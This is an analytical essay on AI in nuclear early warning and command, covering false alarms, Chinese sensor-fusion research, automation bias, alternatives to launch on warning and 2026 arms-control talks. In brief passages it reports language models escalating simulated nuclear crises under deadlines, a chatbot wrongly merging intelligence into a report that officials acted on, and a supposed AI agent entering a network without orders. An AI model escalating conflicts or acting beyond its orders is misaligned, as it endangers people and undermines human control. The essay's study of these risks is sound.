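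Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A crisis brings jamming, the dispersal of forces and perhaps conventional missile fire, so software trained on peacetime data would receive the least familiar data when accuracy mattered most.

An attacker could also exploit the software. If the software learns to ignore signals that resemble reflected sunlight, the attacker has a reason to launch when the sun is at the right angle, or to make its missiles look like glare. Decoys are a problem even without AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon was still asking companies for sensors that could tell decoys from real missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*.

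### What Chinese engineers publish

Chinese engineers have published studies on combining data from missile-warning sensors. Richter and Tom (2026) reviewed some of them in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Researchers at a missile test complex in Xinjiang combined data from several sensors to try to make detection faster and more automatic. Other military researchers used machine learning to turn several measurements of a missile into one output. Some Chinese analysts hope that AI will separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

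Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks firm safeguards requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, even though it has built the infrared satellites and large radars needed to do so. They see a preference for speed, citing praise for the head of a Rocket Force research office who removed security measures that slowed command and control. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed detections.

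Chinese writers know about false alarms. A 2021 article in the military's newspaper cited those of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, and in 2024 the retired senior colonel Zhou Bo warned that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely. But the specific remedies Richter and Tom found were mostly technical, such as combining several scans to reduce errors. They found no detailed proposals for political rules, such as who must confirm a warning.

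Technical papers are weak evidence of what Chinese officers would do during an alarm. They cover engineering, and the rules for deciding whether to believe a warning are probably secret. American systems also combine satellite and radar data, yet Saltini and colleagues report that the United States issues an alert only if at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. The 904 writings were about AI in general and are at least eight years old.

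Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot judge the matter with high confidence. They conclude, more cautiously than they begin, that China does not seem to be pursuing strong two-sensor requirements as a strategic priority. They would think such requirements more likely if fused results only advised operators, if each type of sensor had its own algorithm, or if Chinese leaders discussed false alarms more. They found few of these signs in Chinese journals and public discussion.

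AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. This is some reassurance about automated launch but little evidence about warning, which the study may not have counted as a nuclear decision. The military might also keep nuclear projects out of its published requests.

Schelling's warning model predicts that a state that doubts its second strike will care most about missed attacks, as Chinese engineers may do. Such a state could use all of the gain from sensor fusion to miss fewer attacks, leaving its false alarm rate as high as before.

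### American plans

In 2025 the head of Strategic Command told the US Senate that AI would be "central" to modernising nuclear command, and that people would keep the final say on nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues expect AI mainly to combine warning data and suggest responses. They think this work has probably begun, but they infer that from public documents because much of the system is classified. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" to other military uses of AI, although work continues on protecting the command system from hackers.

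Software that suggests responses may be riskier than software that sorts alarms. Researchers at King's College London had three language models play leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that one of them, GPT-5.2, was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline. Launch on warning always imposes a deadline. The models were playing against each other and were not military systems, so the result does not predict what military decision software would recommend, but it is a reason to test such software under time pressure.

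### Trusting a confident answer

People tend to accept a computer's answer without checking it, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and precise numbers can encourage it. On 5 October 1960, a new American radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% probability. Its signals had bounced off the Moon as it rose over Norway, and the figure was worthless because the computer's calculation had not allowed for the Moon. The station corrected the report before anyone informed the president, according to the political scientist Nathan Orlando, whose article is the subject of RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*.

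A more recent case shows how a false report can lose the signs that it is unreliable as it is passed on. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely and called off the operation.

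The account comes from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources, and a chatbot is very different from missile-warning software. But the officials who received the report could not see that AI had helped write it or how the AI had combined the evidence. They also had time to check the report again, which leaders would hardly have if missiles appeared to be on the way.

AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are unlikely to follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, because they rarely lack confidence in themselves. That is plausible for the decision to fire, but less reassuring about the warning, because leaders have to rely on others for it and may not know how much of it came from software. Leaders under time pressure also tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, as AI Frontiers notes, so an early assessment may be hard to change.

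McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, includes among the biases that affect nuclear leaders the "illusion of validity", the tendency to trust a judgement because the evidence for it seems to fit together. Software that combines sensor data can make the evidence seem consistent by resolving disagreements between sensors before anyone sees them.

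### Too much information, even when it is true

Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026), a contractor's account of its own products, presents AI as a way to help operators who receive more information than they can handle. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect AI to overload leaders, because it can deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can digest them. Both could be right if software relieves the operators but sends more reports up to the leaders.

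Slovic and Lin argue that accurate information would not be enough, because people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, an effect they call psychic numbing. They cite a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants considered a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, with no more American troop deaths. In one group, 31.6% preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the war. In another, 27.6% preferred one that would kill 2 million.

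When participants then saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but 40% now chose one of the two. The comparison made 100,000 deaths look moderate. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, and the scenario was about ending a war rather than responding to a warning. Still, a president choosing from a list of options might be open to the same effect.

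Psychic numbing could also reduce how much evidence leaders demand before they fire. Under Schelling's rule, the less harm they see in wrongly attacking, the less certain they need to be. AI could therefore make a warning more accurate while presenting the options in a way that makes leaders readier to act on it.

### When better warning makes waiting easier

A reliable warning system can calm leaders when it detects nothing. Suppose that in a severe crisis an attack occurs during one watch in 100. If the system misses 2% of attacks and detects nothing, there is still about a 1-in-5,000 chance that an attack has begun. If it misses 0.2%, as in the fusion example, the chance is about 1 in 50,000. Leaders who trusted the system would then have less reason to react to a rumour or a broken communications link. The Chinese focus on missed attacks could therefore make a crisis safer, provided that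 it did not also increase false alarms.

Better warning also makes launch on warning more effective, which may persuade a state to rely on it. In the hypothetical force, a more dependable launch sequence doubled the average number of usable warheads. A government that expects such a gain may see less need to pay for quieter submarines or a sturdier command system.

Lin argues that the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear command depend on a state's wider nuclear posture. He considers AI less risky where the stakes are low and people have time to review its output and can isolate it if it fails. Software that helps dismiss alarms in peacetime can meet most of these conditions if a person checks the result, but software whose verdict leaders must act on within minutes, with no way to undo a mistake, meets almost none.

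A government could therefore use AI to cast doubt on an alarm but never to confirm one. The software would sometimes dismiss a real attack. A state whose submarines are safe could accept that risk, because it could still retaliate afterwards. A state that relies on launching its silo missiles before they are hit would lose them if an attack were dismissed, so it would be tempted to let the software confirm attacks as well.

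## What could a worried state do instead?

A worried state could try to remove its reason to hurry instead of letting software confirm an attack. Each alternative should restore confidence in retaliation without shortening the time to decide. Launch on warning restores confidence but shortens that time. In the invented force, the leaders wanted 50 warheads to survive an attack, but given their doubts they expect only 29 to survive, so they have 21 to make up.

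A worried state could first ask whether it needs 50 warheads. Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that "you only need about ten, if you really want to know the truth" (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). A government that believed this would consider 29 more than enough and could keep its posture unchanged. But Trump also called deep cuts "a hard thing" for him, and no large nuclear power plans its forces as if ten warheads were enough.

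### Staying hidden

The invented state would reach 50 if 65% of its submarine warheads survived instead of 30%. Quieter submarines could achieve that, but they take a long time to develop and build. The US Navy expects its twelve new Columbia-class submarines to cost more than $100 billion, and the first to go on patrol around 2030, well over a decade after design work began. Quiet submarines alarm a rival less than most new weapons do, unless they patrol so close to the rival's coast that their missiles would arrive within minutes.

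A protected patrol area for missile submarines is faster to set up because it relies mostly on forces the state already has. The navy lays mines and seabed microphones near its own coast, and keeps aircraft and warships there to chase off attack submarines. Those ships and aircraft are unavailable elsewhere, and the rival knows roughly where to look for the missile submarines. A conventional battle in those waters could also look like an attempt to sink them.

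Decoys are cheaper. Suppose the rival can destroy 54 of the state's 60 mobile launchers. If the state adds 60 fake launchers that the rival cannot distinguish from real ones, the same attack destroys only 27 real launchers on average. The 33 that survive bring the state's total to 56 surviving warheads. If the rival's software identifies half of the fakes, the total drops to 47. A rival with enough warheads to attack all 120 targets would not need to tell real launchers from fake ones.

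Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND study, makes the broadest case for deception in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that better sensors and software can't give an attacker complete knowledge of the battlefield, because the attacker must still reason from uncertain evidence. Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, highlights the book's idea of "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false radio signals and tricks to fool radar. According to the summary of the argument in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, if these systems work, AI would help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching, and so preserve deterrence.

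Geist's argument fits the evidence on mobile launchers, but it is less useful for calming a state's fears. A state can test its decoys only against its own software, and leaders who overestimate the rival's AI may assume that it can identify them as decoys. Testing the decoys against several different recognition programs would help, but some doubt would remain.

Deception can also do harm if a state uses it in the wrong place. Fake launchers in a forest hide real ones, but fake signals on a rival's warning network could look like the opening of an attack. Deceptive traffic on a state's own command links could confuse the state's officers. Hiding real weapons also makes it harder to show a nervous rival that nothing has moved.

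### Harder shelters and more warheads

The 5% survival rate of the silos could result from an attacker aiming two warheads at each silo, each with a 78% chance of destroying it. Closing the gap would require 26% of the silos to survive, so each warhead's chance would have to fall to about 49%. Since a warhead's destructive radius shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the silo's hardness, the silos would have to become more than three times as hard. An attacker could cancel that gain by landing its warheads a third closer to their targets. Rebuilding 100 silos takes years, and the attacker may be able to improve its guidance system in less time.

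Tunnels are better for mobile launchers because they both hide and shield them. Explosions might block the exits, but crews could dig out and fire days later, which suits leaders who intend to wait.

A state can also hide its missiles among empty shelters. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 large missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that Soviet planners would have had to attack all 4,600. The shelter roofs would have had openings through which Soviet satellites could periodically count the missiles. The plan would have cost tens of billions of dollars and taken up a lot of land, and President Reagan cancelled it in 1981. China's partly filled silo fields may have a similar effect, without the openings.

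More warheads would also close the gap, but inefficiently. At the lower survival rates, the invented state would need 70 more warheads at sea, 210 more on launchers or 420 more in silos to gain 21 survivors. The United States and Russia could load stored warheads onto existing missiles within months or a few years, whereas a smaller power would first have to produce the plutonium. Extra warheads deter the rival but also threaten its forces, and because the rival can't tell which is intended, it may add warheads too. Putting several warheads on each silo missile is the worst way to add them, since it makes each silo a more valuable target and gives its owner more reason to launch early.

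### Getting the order through

Suppose 89 warheads survive but an order would reach the crews only 30% of the time, so the state can expect to fire about 27. Adding a second route that is equally unreliable but independent of the first raises the chance that an order gets through to 51%. A third such route raises it to about 66%, and the expected retaliation to about 58 warheads. Three poor routes can therefore be enough if no single fault can disable them all.

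Such routes include radio aircraft, buried cables, command vehicles that keep moving, and low-frequency transmitters that reach submarines. Some of these take years to build, but a state can equip a few trucks and aircraft much sooner. They don't threaten a rival's weapons, so they give it little reason to build more. But they require people in more places to have access to codes or orders, and each new digital link gives intruders another way in. Bunkers for political leaders can also look like preparation to fight a nuclear war, as Soviet bunkers did to American officials in the 1980s.

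| Measure | Cost and speed | Main side effect | Restores confidence? | Leaves time to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quieter submarines | Very high; a decade or more | Little racing | Yes, if the fear is detection at sea | Yes |
| Protected patrol areas | Moderate; months to years | Ties down ships; risky in a conventional war | Partly | Yes |
| Decoys and deception | Low; months to years | Harder to reassure the rival | Only if leaders trust the decoys | Yes |
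| Harder silos | High; years | Rival improves its accuracy | Briefly | Yes |
| Tunnels | High; years | Rival can't see that launchers are still there | Yes, for launchers | Yes |
| More warheads | High; months to many years | Arms race | Yes, until the rival responds | Yes, except in silos |
| Spare command posts and links | Moderate; months to years | More places to guard | Yes, if the fear is decapitation or cyber attack | Yes |

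For most worried states, backup communications and decoys are the best first purchases because they are quick to set up and do little to provoke rivals. Submarines are a better long-term option for a state that can afford several.

### Waiting for the first explosion

Some measures need only new orders. For example, leaders could decide on a response while missiles are in flight but delay the launch until sensors confirm nuclear explosions on their territory. In 1960 planners at the National Security Council wanted detectors for such explosions, and American GPS satellites now carry them. This would let a leader who expects to die in the attack choose a response beforehand, and cancel it if nothing explodes. Under this rule, the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 could not have led to a launch.

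A state that launches only after the first warheads explode loses the silo missiles they destroy. An attacker who aims two warheads at each silo can't land both at once, because the first explosion could destroy the second warhead. If 22% of the silos survive the first explosion and their missiles leave before the second warhead arrives, 22 silo warheads escape instead of 5. The invented state then has about 46 warheads in total, compared with 29 if it rides out the attack and 95.5 under launch on warning that works 70% of the time. A few decoys would make up the remaining shortfall of four warheads.

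The result is optimistic because crews would have to fire through dust and radiation, and an attacker could keep exploding warheads above the silos to pin the missiles down. A nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb could also meet the condition for firing. Requiring several explosions at places that only another nuclear power would attack makes this much less likely. The order must also expire automatically if no explosion follows, or a false alarm would leave crews with an order to fire that was still in force.

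### Taking missiles off high alert

De-alerting means making a physical change so that missiles can't be fired quickly. Technicians can lock open a switch in each silo so that the missile's motor won't ignite, and undoing this takes hours. They can also remove the warheads and store them elsewhere, and putting them back takes days or weeks. Unlike a promise to wait, these changes still delay a launch if leaders panic.

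Supporters say that taking missiles off alert removes the chance of a mistaken launch. That is true of those missiles while they stay off alert, because a leader who believes a false warning cannot fire them before it becomes clear that no attack is coming. If submarines on patrol can still fire within minutes, the risk is reduced but not eliminated.

Opponents reply that both sides would race to restore their missiles in a crisis, and that whichever finished first might strike. Suppose two rivals each have 100 silo missiles off alert and can restore ten an hour. A side that started six hours early would have 60 missiles ready before the other had any. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, those missiles could attack 30 silos with one warhead each, or 90 with three each. The race is dangerous between states with multiple-warhead missiles and few other forces, and much less so between states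 with submarines at sea. Storing the removed warheads in one depot would be even more dangerous, because one enemy warhead could destroy them all.

The objection about verification is partly right. Nobody can inspect a submarine on patrol to check how long its crew would need to fire. Missiles in silos are easier to inspect. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases and counted the warheads on selected missiles, until the visits stopped in 2020. Similar inspections could confirm that a missile carried no warheads, but they couldn't guarantee that it would carry none a week later, although satellites might detect the convoys bringing warheads back.

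The one large precedent for standing down nuclear forces dates from September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older Minuteman missiles off alert. Within days, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would do the same with about 500 missiles. Neither step needed a treaty, and neither side then raced to put its forces back on alert. But relations between the two countries were unusually good, and the American missiles were due for retirement anyway.

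De-alerting gives leaders more time but doesn't make their weapons harder to destroy, so a state that doubts its second strike would be right to protect its weapons first. China can avoid high alert more easily than the United States or Russia. If its silo missiles still lack warheads, it has no long-standing alert practice to end and only needs to keep the warheads off.

### What the feared rival can do

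The rival can ease the worried state's fear more directly, because it owns the capabilities that cause that fear. It could agree to keep attack submarines and underwater drones out of the other side's patrol areas. Compliance would be hard to check, because the quietest submarines and drones are hard to detect. The agreement would also protect ordinary warships in the same waters, which the US Navy would be unlikely to accept in the South China Sea. A ban on sensors and drones near submarine bases would be narrower and easier to check, since each state can sweep the approaches to its own ports. It would matter most for small fleets, whose submarines a rival could follow as they leave port.

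A promise not to attack command systems through cyberspace is harder to check, because intrusions are hard to find and trace. The promise might still deter some operations, because a government that broke it would have to explain itself if the other side traced the software. It would work better if it covered spying inside nuclear networks as well as sabotage, since the victim can't tell them apart in time, but intelligence agencies would resist that.

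Giving notice of missile launches is the most practical measure. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. Such notice could have prevented one of the four alarms that reached a threat assessment conference in 1979 and early 1980, the one over Soviet submarine missiles fired from the Kuril Islands. Notice helps only if it reaches the radar crews, and Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch never reached the Russian crews.

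Shared warning data could help with other kinds of false alarm, because each side could see whether the other's sensors had detected anything. American and Russian officers monitored launch data together in Colorado over New Year 2000, in case the date change disrupted their computers. Later that year the two presidents agreed to build a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened. A state that feared a surprise attack would hardly trust the suspected attacker's data as evidence that no attack was coming, so the centre would have been more useful for explaining odd signals in peacetime.

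Each state can also review its own safeguards without another state's agreement. A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent check on whether nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken and unauthorised use. An American commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick carried out a review in the early 1990s that helped lead the Navy to fit coded locks to its missile submarines by 1997. Congress ordered a new review in 2021.

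AI makes such reviews harder. Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that reviewers can no longer assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, or that engineers can test a technology adequately before use. Nuclear operators and the developers of the most advanced models mostly don't understand each other's fields. She wants reviews to cover AI in intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, where it can shape a leader's view of an attack even when a human still gives the order. A review does little for survivability unless it finds a weak link in the command system. Its results are usually secret, so it reassures a rival only if governments exchange some of what they learn.

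### What is in force in late 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and Washington never answered Moscow's offer to keep to its central limits informally, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. FAS's *The Aftermath* warned that without a deal the two countries would plan for the worst case, expand their forces and know less about each other. Doubts about survival grow under these conditions. But the treaty limited the number of weapons and did not cover launch times, so most of the measures that reduce the risk of a mistaken launch remained after it expired.

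| | US and Russia | China and Russia | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on deployed nuclear weapons | None since February 2026 | None | None |
| Notice of missile launches | By agreement | By agreement | China gave voluntary notice of Pacific tests in 2024 and 2026 |
| Round-the-clock risk reduction centres | One in each country | Russia only | US only |

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* proposes filling the gaps in the last two columns with a three-way notification agreement and a Chinese risk reduction centre. More ambitiously, it suggests that all three states voluntarily observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would be unlikely to exceed that limit even if it loaded all its launchers. That makes the limit acceptable to Beijing, but it also means the limit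 would do nothing to keep Chinese silos off alert.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They named no steps or dates. China and the United States had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Beijing declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) points out that China still has less reason to accept a cap because its arsenal is far smaller than theirs.

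American and Chinese officials have held separate talks on AI, with a first round in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

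Afterwards Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That goes beyond the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. A submarine hunt that relied on AI from start to finish would comply as long as an officer ordered the attack.

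The incident channel could do more for nuclear stability, because it might let one government tell the other that an AI agent had broken into a network without orders. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both leaders should quickly hear of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. A government could also falsely call a deliberate intrusion an accident, but an explanation that Beijing could check against its own logs would still be better than none.

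The nuclear declaration doesn't mention AI, and the public accounts of the AI talks don't mention limits on tracking submarines or launchers. So far, neither dialogue has addressed the fear that AI will expose a state's nuclear forces.

### Why the state with the AI lead might hold back

A limit on AI-assisted tracking or cyber attack hurts the leading state more than its rival, because the leader gives up an ability its rival may not have. The United States is in that position now. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent described the lead of American laboratories as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates the talks. Beijing has little wish to sign rules that might keep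 it in second place.

Some strategists think a lead in AI could become decisive. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued that superintelligent AI might make a disarming strike possible, and that rivals should deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects that go too far. A state that expected such a lead would think restraint meant giving it up.

The leader's best reason for restraint is that a mistaken launch would hit its own country. By Horowitz's reasoning, a rival that trusts its second strike is also less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. The leader can apply the break-even rule to itself. Suppose it faces a 10 in 10,000 chance of nuclear attack each year, and better tracking would let it prevent one such attack in ten, lowering the chance by 1 in 10,000. If the tracking frightens its rival into a launch posture that adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly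 chance of a mistaken launch, the leader is less safe. The benefit is small because a disarming strike must find nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons, but the rival becomes afraid as soon as it thinks the tracking might work.

American restraint on AI alone might not change China's plans, because China began moving towards launch on warning before AI could threaten its forces. That restraint would have to come with restraint on missile defence and conventional precision weapons, which Chinese writers complain about more. Leaders may also doubt that a rival will believe any promise it can't check.

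A lead in AI software doesn't guarantee a lead in other technologies, though. If Horowitz is right that China could take the lead in deploying undersea technology within 10 to 15 years, a rule that kept drones away from submarine bases would protect American submarines too, and the United States would get better terms by negotiating it now than later.

The leading state can help a rival in some ways without giving up any AI capability. In 1962 the Kennedy administration publicly described the idea behind its new coded locks for nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that Moscow would fit similar ones. Today the leading state could similarly advise its rival on testing warning software or on backup communications. Advice on communications would also make the rival's retaliation more certain, so only a government that had given up hope of disarming the rival would offer it.
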